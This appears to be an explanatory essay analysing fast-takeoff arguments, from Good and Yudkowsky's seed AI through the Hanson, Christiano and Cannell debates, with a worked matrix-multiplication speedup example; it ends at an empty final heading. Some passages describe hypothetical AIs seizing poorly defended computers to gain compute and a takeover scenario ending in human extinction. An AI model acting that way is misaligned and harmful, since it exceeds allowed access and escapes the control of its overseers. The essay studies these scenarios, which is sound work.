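# AI That Rewrites Its Own Code: Fast Takeoff Through Software and the Limits of Hardware Efficiency

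## Software, hardware and the two kinds of efficiency

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves itself or its successors, and the improved systems do the next round of improving. In the simplest case, an AI that is good at programming edits its own program. The edited program runs better on the same machine, which makes the AI a slightly better programmer, and it edits the program again. If each round makes the next one quicker, the AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days to months. People in the field call this a fast takeoff. Older terms for it are "hard takeoff" and "foom".

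In this scenario, nobody buys more chips or designs better ones. Any improvement would have to come from the program getting more out of every calculation the chips already do, and it is far from obvious how much more there is to get.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work would also design better machines, setting off the explosion. His argument works whether the machine edits itself or builds another, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical treatment that starts from Good's passage, counts both as recursive self-improvement. The self-editing version owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of what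 is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code, rewrites it to become more intelligent, and then uses the added intelligence to rewrite it again. He expected this to continue until the AI reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called an extremely rapid takeoff the most likely scenario.

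### What there is to edit

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of a program and a set of weights. The program, fairly short by the standards of commercial software, defines the network's structure (its architecture), trains it and then runs it. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that hold nearly everything the model has learned. Nobody writes the weights; the training program starts with random ones, passes huge quantities of text and other data through the network, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the output less wrong. In 1999 it was natural to picture an AI whose intelligence was in its code, which one programmer had written and a cleverer one could improve.

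An AI that opened its own files would therefore find readable code and a large set of numbers. Most of its ability is in the numbers, which hardly anyone can improve by reading them.

This is why a deep edit to the code usually means training new weights. If the AI designs a better architecture, most of the old weights are useless in it, because training tuned each one for its place in the old network. If the AI invents a better training method, the existing model is no more capable until somebody runs it. Both improvements require a training run, which produces what is, strictly speaking, a successor. The run takes time and chips, and how much of each it takes matters a great deal to economic models of the process.

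Developers often train a finished model a little further instead of retraining it from scratch. The LoRA technique does this with little compute by fitting a small set of extra numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that first edits the software around the model, then updates the weights by reinforcement learning (training by reward) when those edits stop bringing gains.

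Weight-space programming is an exception to the rule that weights change only by training. In this young line of research, a language model writes code that alters a network's weights directly. Because self-training can drift over repeated rounds, the system in *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) keeps an edit only if it passes a fixed outside test on problems that the editing model never sees. So even here, the AI has to propose changes and have them tested, because it can't simply look at its weights and see what to fix.

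Many other edits take effect immediately. Kernels are the small routines that carry out the network's arithmetic on the chip, and a faster kernel gives the same answers sooner. The program that runs the model can also search, by having the model try several solutions and keeping the best, and a better way of choosing what to try needs no new weights. Edits can also change the scaffold, or harness, which is everything developers wrap around a model to turn it into a working agent, such as its instructions (prompts), memory and tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts the literature by whether a method updates the model or the scaffold.

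*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists two early cases of AI helping AI research that show the practical difference. In one, AI found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, which can only help models that haven't been trained yet. In the other, AI designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices. Running a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, so this kind of gain can in principle speed up existing models.

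*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a self-improving system as a pair, S = (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is all the code the system can change. The paper assumes that any given W has a best achievable quality, V\*(W), which no scaffold the model can construct will exceed. This assumption is plausible, since excellent tools don't make a weak model strong, but it leaves open how high the ceiling is. The paper also warns that frozen weights alone are not enough evidence that improvement will level off. A system confined to a fixed set of possible programs will run out of better ones, but one that keeps writing itself new kinds of tools keeps enlarging the set, which makes its progress much harder to predict.

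### Counting computation

Measuring these gains requires a few units. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. A joule is the energy that a machine drawing one watt uses in one second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a gain of six orders of magnitude is a millionfold gain.

Hardware efficiency is how much computation a machine does per joule of energy, or per dollar. Software efficiency, also known as algorithmic efficiency, is how much useful performance a program gets from each unit of computation. Suppose a chip does 10^15 FLOP per second and draws 1,000 watts, which gives it a hardware efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule. If a model running on it needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP to write one word, it writes five words per joule. Replacing it with a smaller model that writes just as well with half the arithmetic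 doubles output to ten words per joule, while the chip still does 10^12 FLOP per joule. Keeping the original model and doubling the chip's FLOP per joule would also double output. Either change halves the energy used per word, but a better model can be used as soon as it is ready, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first.

Faster kernels don't fit neatly into either kind of efficiency. Chips seldom reach their rated speed, because their arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. If a better kernel raises a chip from 40% of its rated speed to 60%, the same chip does more FLOP for roughly the same energy. It makes most sense to count this as a software gain, since it comes from editing code. But a chip that starts at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 this way. Software can also cut the number of FLOP that a task needs, and nobody knows the minimum for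 a task like doing research.

A model that searches through a hundred solutions to a problem will often beat one that tries a single solution, but it also uses about a hundred times the computation. The improvement comes from the added computing power. Search counts as a gain in software efficiency only if the program gets a better answer with the same amount of computation.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses an economic model of the process, L = C × A, in which the total amount of AI labour (L) is the computing power devoted to the work (C) multiplied by the computational efficiency of the AI (A). If C is fixed, L can grow only if A does. A software intelligence explosion would be accelerating progress driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips unchanged.

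The paper cautions that A measures how efficiently an AI does its work, not how intelligent it is, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour more than an explosion in intelligence. A million copies of a competent researcher may or may not match one brilliant researcher. The paper therefore treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

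Computing power, or compute, has several uses. Training compute is used to produce a model's weights, inference compute to run the finished model, and experiment compute to test ideas before researchers commit to a full training run. All three compete for the same chips, but a saving in one need not carry over to another. For example, a training method that reaches the same quality with half the FLOP can leave the finished model needing just as much compute to run as before.

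A self-improving AI needs compute for experiments because it can't know whether a change to its own training works until the change has been tested, normally in a smaller training run. A faster-thinking AI would come up with ideas sooner, but it would still have to wait for the chips to run the tests.

### The physical floor

Physics limits hardware efficiency, at least for ordinary computers. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that erasing one bit of information must give off at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. Here T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, roughly 300 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.018 electronvolts, often rounded to 0.02.

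Erasing a bit takes energy because it forces a device that could have been in either of two states into one. This lowers the device's entropy by k ln 2, and since total entropy cannot fall, the surroundings must gain at least as much, normally as heat. Reversible computing could avoid this energy use by never discarding information, so that every step can run backwards and no entropy has to pass to the surroundings.

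Ordinary computers discard information all the time. A machine that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the sum, for example, starts with 16 bits and ends with at most 9. It loses at least 7 bits, so it must release at least 7 kT ln 2 of heat into its surroundings. Landauer's reasoning sets a minimum but does not guarantee that any device can reach it, and he noted that the components of his day gave off vastly more. Four decades later, Bennett (2003) wrote in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that almost all data processing still dissipated far more than the limit requires.

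Landauer doubted that a reversible computer could be useful, because he thought it would have to record every intermediate result and would soon fill its memory. His colleague Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this. Any deterministic computation can be rewritten as a series of reversible steps, as long as it keeps a copy of its input. According to Bennett, the rewritten version need not take much more time or memory than the original.

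Reversible hardware is harder to build. In designs that tolerate thermal noise, the energy lost per step approaches zero only as the machine runs more and more slowly. Designs that lose no energy at full speed must be isolated from all outside noise. Jacob Cannell, who used the Landauer limit to argue against Yudkowsky's scenario in 2023, grants that reversible machines could in principle beat the limit. But in the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to him, he wrote that they may never be practical at room temperature and that almost nobody is working on them. He and others generally use "the limit" to mean the limit for machines that erase information.

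For those machines, kT ln 2 is the least heat that erasing one bit can give off. The program determines how many bits are erased during a task. A program that reaches the same answer in half the steps erases roughly half as many bits and gives off about half the heat, even though the chip is no closer to the Landauer limit.

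## The argument that an AI rewriting its own code would improve very fast

Yudkowsky made his fullest early case for a fast takeoff in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky predicted that at some point an AI would become far more capable than anything else around, and that this would take weeks or hours, not years or decades. Most of his argument is in two posts, "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", which were later collected with the rest of the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in an academic book on global catastrophes, gives a shorter version. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report, treats the subject as a problem about returns on investment.

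The argument comes down to five premises:

1. An AI that is good at designing minds can work on its own mind.
2. Anyone with access to code can change it at once, which isn't true of brains.
3. Human minds are far from the best possible software.
4. One improvement opens the way to others.
5. A lot more computing power is available at short notice.

Yudkowsky thought any one of several things could cause a sudden jump, so refuting one premise may only weaken the case, depending on which premise it is.

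### What each premise rests on

Suppose somebody asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming job, except that the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm. The AI can install the new one in itself and start its next job with a better memory. Nothing like this has happened in human history. Natural selection built the brain, brains developed science, and science produced bridges, but people have not used what they learned to redesign the brain. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2008 chapter that human knowledge builds on itself, but our brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago.

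Takeoff requires this loop. It is hard to dispute that the loop could exist, because AI systems are partly programs and an AI that programs well can work on them. But such a loop can yield little improvement. Yudkowsky's own example is an optimising compiler, which translates programs into fast machine code. Running the compiler on itself produces a compiler that works perhaps 50% faster. The faster compiler still produces the same translations as the old one, so running it on itself again gains nothing. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, got a little further before it too stopped improving.

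The next advantage is that an AI's code is easy to edit. Nobody can load a better algorithm into a human brain, whereas an AI can be running new code minutes after somebody writes it. This affects how fast a takeoff would be more than whether one happens. If every improvement had to wait three months for a training run, an AI might still end up far beyond humans, but it couldn't do so in a week. Caution also takes time. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of ways an AI might improve itself, includes the risks of modifying code while running it, and Yudkowsky accepted that a project which made its AI prove each change safe would fall behind a careless rival.

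Yudkowsky argues that human minds are poor software. He points out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even though a brain has something like 10^14 processing elements. Brains evolved without foresight, as natural selection kept whichever random changes helped, and they were limited to neurons that fire about a hundred times a second. In a comment during the debate, he guessed that a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, but said he had no real numbers to support this.

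In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's algorithms are no closer to the best possible software than its neurons are to the physical limits of hardware. He has elsewhere put the hardware gap at a factor of about half a million, and Cannell's 2023 reconstruction of the argument concentrates on this gap. But the energy a neuron wastes is not evidence of how well the brain's algorithms use what the neurons compute. Yudkowsky is much more confident in the software gap than the evidence warrants. People may be bad at arithmetic only because evolution never selected them for it, and their weakness at it doesn't show how much computation a good researcher needs. He describes his low opinion of the brain's design as an impression from long acquaintance with the field, and admits that no single study supports it.

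The argument partly works without this premise, as long as the AI's own software starts far from the best possible. That could be true even if evolution had made the brain nearly perfect, but in that case self-editing would only bring the AI up to about human efficiency. Its developers could run many fast copies of a good researcher, which might still change the world quickly, but they wouldn't have a mind that thinks better than a human using the same amount of computation.

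Yudkowsky relies mostly on evolution to support the claim that one improvement makes others possible. Natural selection didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to reach *Homo erectus*. Nor did it need a vastly bigger brain, since ours is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that the difficulty of producing better minds did not rise steeply before human level, and he sees no reason why it should do so just beyond. He also notes that hominid brains grew while their algorithms were improving. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being useful enough to justify that energy, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient.

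The fossil record gives only limited support for this argument, as Yudkowsky partly acknowledges. Selection for intelligence probably got stronger over time, which would hide diminishing returns. Much of our advantage over chimpanzees may also come from language, which lets knowledge build up over generations but can only be acquired once by a species. Yudkowsky replies that humans are unlikely to have already crossed every important threshold.

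Engineers may also hit diminishing returns that evolution never met, because evolution tries changes blindly while engineers take the easiest gains first. Diminishing returns are common in engineering, though in 2008 Yudkowsky dismissed this argument as a story made up to get a gentle takeoff. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* argued that a program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. That is correct for a task that needs a known minimum amount of computation. Research has no known minimum, so the arithmetic implies that an AI's improvement would end at some point, but not when. If the improvements end early, there is no fast takeoff, even if the other premises are true.

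An AI could also improve faster by using spare computing power. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or rents a bigger cloud. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it work only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five. Later improvements would also be worth more because they would apply to a much larger system. Yudkowsky compares this to a $1 million innovation that makes a company 1% more efficient, which is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company.

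He counted chip speed as another reserve. A 2 GHz processor runs 20 million cycles in the time a neuron takes to fire once, and he suspected that the right program could turn much of this speed into faster thought.

A sudden supply of extra machines could sustain a self-improvement loop that would otherwise be too weak to continue, although the machines don't count as a software gain.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

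Returns on cognitive reinvestment are the gains in thinking ability that an AI gets from working to improve itself. Yudkowsky explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

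For an AI, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Suppose an AI starts with 100 improvements and k never changes:

| k | New improvements after 100 rounds | New improvements after 1,000 rounds | Total if it runs forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 37 | fewer than 1 | 10,000 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 100 | unlimited |
| 1.01 | 270 | 2.1 million | unlimited |

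The values 0.99 and 1.01 differ by only 2%, and someone watching the first few rounds could hardly tell them apart. In practice k would change, falling as the AI used up the easy improvements and perhaps rising as it became a better programmer.

People who expect k to be low usually point out that many problems in computer science take exponentially more computing power for each additional step in performance, so returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that put a million units of work into improving itself would get back six (using base-10 logarithms). Reinvesting those six would raise its return only to about 6.000003, so it would gain almost nothing by continuing. Yudkowsky calls this the intelligence fizzle. He contrasts it with an intelligence explosion and with an "intelligence combustion", in which k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the world economy.

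The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. Fermi's pile ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which gave the team plenty of time to shut it down. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. The prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had a k of only 0.9946, so they couldn't have kept the reaction going by themselves. If they alone had reached 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

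Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to be "prompt critical", meaning that it can improve enough through new code and rented machines without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. An AI choosing between investments would also prefer the quick ones, because it could reinvest their gains sooner. A gain of 0.1% an hour, compounded over a year, comes to roughly 6,300-fold, which is much more than a single hundredfold gain over the same period.

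Training runs slow self-improvement much as the late neutrons slow a chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.02 others. If all of these take effect within a day, the AI's rate of improvement doubles every 35 days. If only 0.6 take effect within a day and the other 0.42 have to wait for a three-month training run, the rate still grows, because the total is still 1.02, but it takes about three and a half years to double. A k above 1 is therefore not enough for a fast takeoff. Either the quick edits have to bring k above 1 on their own, or the slow ones have to become much quicker.

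### Stall or explosion

In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky also argued that a self-improving AI is unlikely to settle into steady growth. He compared self-improvement to reinvesting interest. If you hold a $100 bond that pays 10% a year and spend the interest, you collect $500 over fifty years. If you reinvest it, you end up with about $11,700. In symbols, y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is an exponential. Human technology already grows roughly exponentially, even though the brains developing it have stayed the same. If the technology starts improving the brains too, Yudkowsky reasoned, growth should either accelerate rapidly or stall, because a gentle rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a condition he called the soft-takeoff keyhole.

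The range of conditions under which growth neither explodes nor stalls is wider than he suggests. A simple model is the equation dy/dt = y^a, with y starting at 1. If a is 2, the solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. No physical system does that, but the growth is explosive. If a is 1, growth is exponential. If a is 0.5, the solution is y = (1 + t/2)², which keeps rising without exploding. Exponential growth requires a to be exactly 1, but any value between 0 and 1 gives growth that is slower than exponential and never stalls.

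Yudkowsky didn't believe that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI, and he made only qualitative predictions. He also expected most AIs to get stuck. In the comments on his post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson replied that if adding recursion means adding a power to the growth equation, then which AIs would do that is an open question. Neither I. J. Good's argument nor the analogy with the bond settles it.

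### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought an economy run by machine minds might double every one to twelve months, but he doubted that a single system could grow that fast on its own while the rest of the world did nothing.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, about as good a start on self-improving technology as anyone could expect. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are never enough, because tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He thought minds were like cities, with parts that depend on each other in so many ways that nobody knows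 enough to redesign the whole. He also thought that a mind or city that improves gradually won't suddenly leave the others behind.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them, so the loop of self-improvement was never closed. He also thought AIs would find it hard to share improvements. Two AIs with different designs would store what they know in different forms, and a change to one AI's code would be useless in the other. He pointed to AI research at the time, where programmers shared datasets and a few general algorithms but almost never plugged ready-made knowledge from one system into another. If AIs did learn to trade improvements, they would trade them with each other. He wrote in his debate with Hanson that humans would be like a country that can't adopt any of the new technologies.

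Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and by 2013 Yudkowsky had come to think that a takeoff spread across many AIs was "not completely unthinkable". He still leaned towards a single winner, because he thought a seven-day lead could become very large if returns were high enough.

Events since then have mostly supported Hanson's view on sharing. Nearly all leading language models use variants of one architecture, the transformer. Developers routinely build on another team's trained weights or train one model on another's output, which is very close to the trade in ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. But the leading companies keep their best weights and methods secret, so one firm could still hold on to a large lead.

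Hanson's objection is mainly about who takes off rather than how fast. If thousands of AIs in hundreds of firms improve each other's software, their combined ability could rise as fast as in Yudkowsky's story, or faster. Only the claim about thousands of small insights bears on speed, because an AI would have to find and test those insights one at a time.

### Christiano's gradual picture

The second well-known opponent is Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats his dispute with Yudkowsky as a continuation of Yudkowsky's dispute with Hanson. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that before anybody builds an AI that is superb at AI research, somebody will build one that is slightly worse, and people will use it because even a mediocre research assistant is useful. Research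 would speed up a little at first and then a lot, and the economy would be changing well before any AI could do all of the research itself.

Christiano defines a gradual, or "slow", takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The world economy currently takes about two decades to double, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than any economic growth in history.

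The example of Fermi's pile supports Christiano's view as well as Yudkowsky's. The team drew out the control rod in stages, and the neutron level rose and then levelled off after each stage until the last, when it kept climbing. A pile below the threshold still multiplies neutrons from outside by a factor of 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If we treat human researchers as the outside source, an AI with a k of 0.9 would make them ten times as productive, even though its improvement would come to a halt without them.

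There can be a real threshold at k = 1 and a long build-up before it. If k takes ten years to rise from 0.5 to 1, everybody will see the threshold coming, but if it rises that far in a single training run, Yudkowsky is right for practical purposes.

He does expect a jump at about the point where an AI can do AI theory as well as human researchers and could, as he puts it, rewrite the standard textbook. His historical evidence is the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which arose without much change in brain layout, though he says this only "lightly" suggests a threshold. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful, so they are less likely to leave a large, easy gain unused until the last moment. This seems right for gains that developers know how to look for, but it is less reassuring about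 an ability that is of little use until it is nearly complete. Fully automated research might be like that if the one step the AI can't do holds up all the others.

### What deep learning did to the picture

The seed AI was supposed to be a program that understood its own source code. Neural networks, which later overtook every other approach, fit that description poorly. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Recursive Self-Improvement* lists them among the designs that would have a harder time improving themselves, because nobody designed them for it.

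In 2008 Yudkowsky described a scenario in which programmers with only partial insight build a mind that does many tasks well but can't handle changes to itself. Researchers would drive its progress, which would be fairly smooth, perhaps up to the level of an average human. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. This is a fair description of most of the deep learning era.

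He also said his analysis ruled out researchers pushing such an AI smoothly past very smart humans without setting off an intelligence explosion. Current models are good enough at some kinds of intellectual work to make this a real test of his analysis, and it is a better test than most arguments about AI provide.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from AI that developers grow by training. The book still mentions self-improvement. A passage quoted in *Book Review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* describes superintelligence as able to "reflect on and improve itself", in a list that also includes science, invention and planning. But the book's central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. That claim would hold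 however long the building took, and even if ordinary researchers did all of it. According to the online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, the first chapter also discusses whether intelligence has a practical ceiling. A high ceiling leaves room for superintelligence but doesn't determine how fast anyone will get there.

People who still defend a fast software takeoff now expect it to come from automated research rather than from a program that edits itself. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes a software loop in which AI develops better training algorithms, synthetic data, post-training (the further training that makes a raw model useful) and ways of using computing power while a model runs. Forethought treats the design of better chips by AI as a separate loop. In the software loop, AI works as human researchers do, by thinking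 of a method, testing it and training the next model with it, so it does not have to understand its own weights.

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, gives the boldest version of the argument. It claims that hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, at least five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. Five orders of magnitude spread evenly over ten years would roughly triple software efficiency each year, while the automated researchers would have to multiply it by 100,000 in a single year.

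Each of Yudkowsky's premises takes a different form in this version. The AI improves its successors, and many improvements have to wait for training. The room for improvement is whatever today's training methods leave unused, so the quality of human brains hardly matters. The spare computing power is the chips that companies already own, which could run a huge number of copies as soon as one model is good enough.

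The meaning of "recursive" has also broadened. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies "recursive self-improvement" to cases ranging from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. In 2008 Yudkowsky complained about people who used the term for human progress in general. His complaint had some merit, because a loop in which humans do nearly every step can't run much faster than humans work.

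Automated research removes that limit, but Aschenbrenner's hundreds of millions of copies would still be competing with their own experiments for chips.

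## The objection that better algorithms leave the hardware's efficiency unchanged

In April 2023 Jacob Cannell, an engineer who ran a marketplace for rented AI chips, attacked Yudkowsky's scenario in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong. As Cannell describes it, a team builds a roughly human-level AI that runs on ordinary graphics chips (GPUs). The AI "rewrites its own source code", and each more efficient version improves the code further, until its intelligence per dollar and per joule has risen by many orders of magnitude. It then invents powerful nanotechnology and kills everyone within days or hours.

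Cannell argued that an AI could take off fast by rewriting its own code only if there were an enormous amount of waste for it to remove. He mainly disputed a passage from late 2021 in which Yudkowsky estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell thinks this is badly wrong and that the brain is close to the practical limit for a computer that erases information. He reasoned that if the brain wastes little, an AI starting at human level has little to gain by improving itself.

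A commenter soon objected under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil. The commenter was almost certainly Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had already argued with Cannell under the first post. He wrote that Yudkowsky does not believe an AI can make its hardware more thermodynamically efficient by rewriting the code that runs on it. Rewriting code is algorithmic progress, he argued, so thermodynamic limits are irrelevant to it.

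Cannell asked in reply where the gain of many orders of magnitude would come from. He said it had to come from some mix of software and hardware, and he understood Yudkowsky to expect much of it from software at first and more from hardware later, probably through nanotechnology. He also asked why Yudkowsky had brought up thermodynamics if it was beside the point.

The question is fair, and the 2021 passage that Cannell quotes at length partly answers it. Yudkowsky was arguing that somebody could in principle build an AI that thinks far more efficiently than a brain. He gave the waste in neurons as one reason, and added that the brain's software isn't even 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum. The passage therefore contains a hardware claim (a factor of half a million) and a software claim (a factor of more than a hundred), and neither is about speed. An AI that only edits code could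 take advantage of the room for improvement in software, but not in hardware.

Habryka also thought there were many other ways to get more computation, such as making more GPUs. Cannell considered making GPUs far too slow for a takeoff lasting days. Another commenter asked why Cannell spent so long on hardware if his target was a software takeoff, and called his arguments about software far weaker than those about hardware. The commenter added that Cannell had to rule out every route, because an AI able to design much better hardware could take off that way instead.

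Cannell replied that his hardware argument was meant to rule out nanotechnology. If software gains ran out, Yudkowsky's AI might still use molecular machines to build itself a new datacentre, but thermodynamic limits suggest that the new one would not be vastly better. He admitted that his argument about software was "softer and less quantitative". He had already conceded under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that, once people agree there is no easy route to nanotechnology, the main crux is how much slack there is in software.

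The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Neither side thought that editing a program changes the physics of a chip, and Cannell accepted that a takeoff on existing chips depends mostly on software. We can't work out from thermodynamics how much software can still improve.

### Cannell's formula

On 27 April Cannell published a follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), which sets out the possible sources of improvement in a formula. Writing I for intelligence, he suggests that an AI's total is limited by something like

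I = min( I/FLOP × FLOP/J × J , I/FLOP × FLOP/$ × $ )

J and $ are the energy, in joules, and the money available. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, how much an agent's choice of action affects the future it will observe. The first product is what the AI can do with its energy, the second is what it can do with its money, and the smaller of the two is the limit.

I/FLOP is software efficiency, and it appears in both products, so we can take it outside:

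I = I/FLOP × min( FLOP/J × J , FLOP/$ × $ )

The Landauer limit caps FLOP/J for ordinary computers, but it doesn't apply to I/FLOP. Better software also helps whether the AI is short of energy or money, while a more energy-efficient chip helps only if energy is the bottleneck.

Suppose a chip does 10^12 FLOP per joule and a task takes 10^15 FLOP, so the task uses 1,000 joules. If the program is rewritten to do the same task in 10^13 FLOP, the task uses only 10 joules, even though the chip still does 10^12 FLOP per joule.

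Suppose an AI has a billion joules (about 280 kilowatt-hours) and $100 to rent these chips, at 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Its energy is enough for 10^21 FLOP, but its money buys only 10^20, so it can do 100,000 tasks with the old program. Doubling the chips' FLOP per joule at the same rent would leave that number unchanged, but switching to the new program would raise it to ten million.

Whether energy is the scarce resource matters to Cannell's argument, because a thermodynamic limit constrains only energy. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he said he thought energy would be a tight constraint on a superintelligence, but agreed that by itself it would not be an especially tight one on an early human-level AI, which is the system that is supposed to take off.

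Taken literally, the formula makes an AI's intelligence proportional to the computation it uses. This conflicts with Cannell's assumption elsewhere in the same post that each further step in ability takes ten times as much computation as the one before. On that assumption, a hundredfold gain in software efficiency, though equivalent to having a hundred times as many chips, makes an AI two steps more capable, not a hundred times more intelligent.

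### One calculation, nine programs

Rewriting a program can make it run far faster on the same machine. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on writing fast software, Leiserson (2018) took a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers and made it faster step by step. Gu's course slides, *Algorithm Engineering*, reuse the example and cite a dissertation by Tao Schardl for the details of the experiment. Leiserson and colleagues used it again in a 2020 article, *There's plenty of room at the Top*, with slightly different timings.

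| Version of the program | Seconds | Gain over the previous version | Share of the machine's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Work shared among all the cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Tables split into small blocks | 1.30 | 2.3× | 13% |
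| Vector instructions added by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 42% |

The first two gains come from changing the programming language. The computer has to interpret each Python instruction every time it runs, whereas a compiler translates C into machine code in advance. Java is in between. The reordered loops do the same calculations in a different sequence, so that the program reads numbers that are next to each other in memory. Switching on optimisation makes the compiler do more work to produce fast machine code.

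Until then, the program has used only one of the machine's 18 processor cores, so sharing the work among all of them makes it 18 times faster. Splitting the tables into blocks helps because a small block fits in the fast memory close to a core, where the program can use each number many times before fetching more. Finally, a vector instruction does the same arithmetic on several numbers at once.

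Altogether, the calculation time falls from almost six hours to less than half a second, a speedup of about 53,000 times. Even if the final version made the machine draw five times as much power, it would use roughly one ten-thousandth of the energy the Python version does.

Yet every version does the same arithmetic, about 137 billion FLOP, because none of them uses a method of multiplying tables that needs fewer multiplications. Unlike the task that went from 10^15 to 10^13 FLOP, this program got faster because more of the chip was doing useful work.

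It also shows that the objection to Cannell needs to specify what hardware efficiency means. Rewriting the code greatly increased the FLOP per joule that the machine actually delivered while running the program, but did not change the maximum it could deliver. Habryka's point is correct for the maximum, which is also what a physical limit applies to.

An AI is unlikely to find another factor of 53,000 in its own code. The original Python was very slow, and the final version already ran at 42% of the machine's peak speed, so better use of the same circuits could have made it at most 2.4 times faster. Intel's ready-made library did the calculation in 0.41 seconds, so any programmer could have had nearly all of the gain by calling it. Developers already run large neural networks on similarly tuned routines. Much of the surrounding code is in Python, but it uses those routines for the heavy arithmetic.

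Any much larger gain would have to come from doing less arithmetic, or arithmetic of a cheaper kind.

### Does the objection defeat Cannell's argument?

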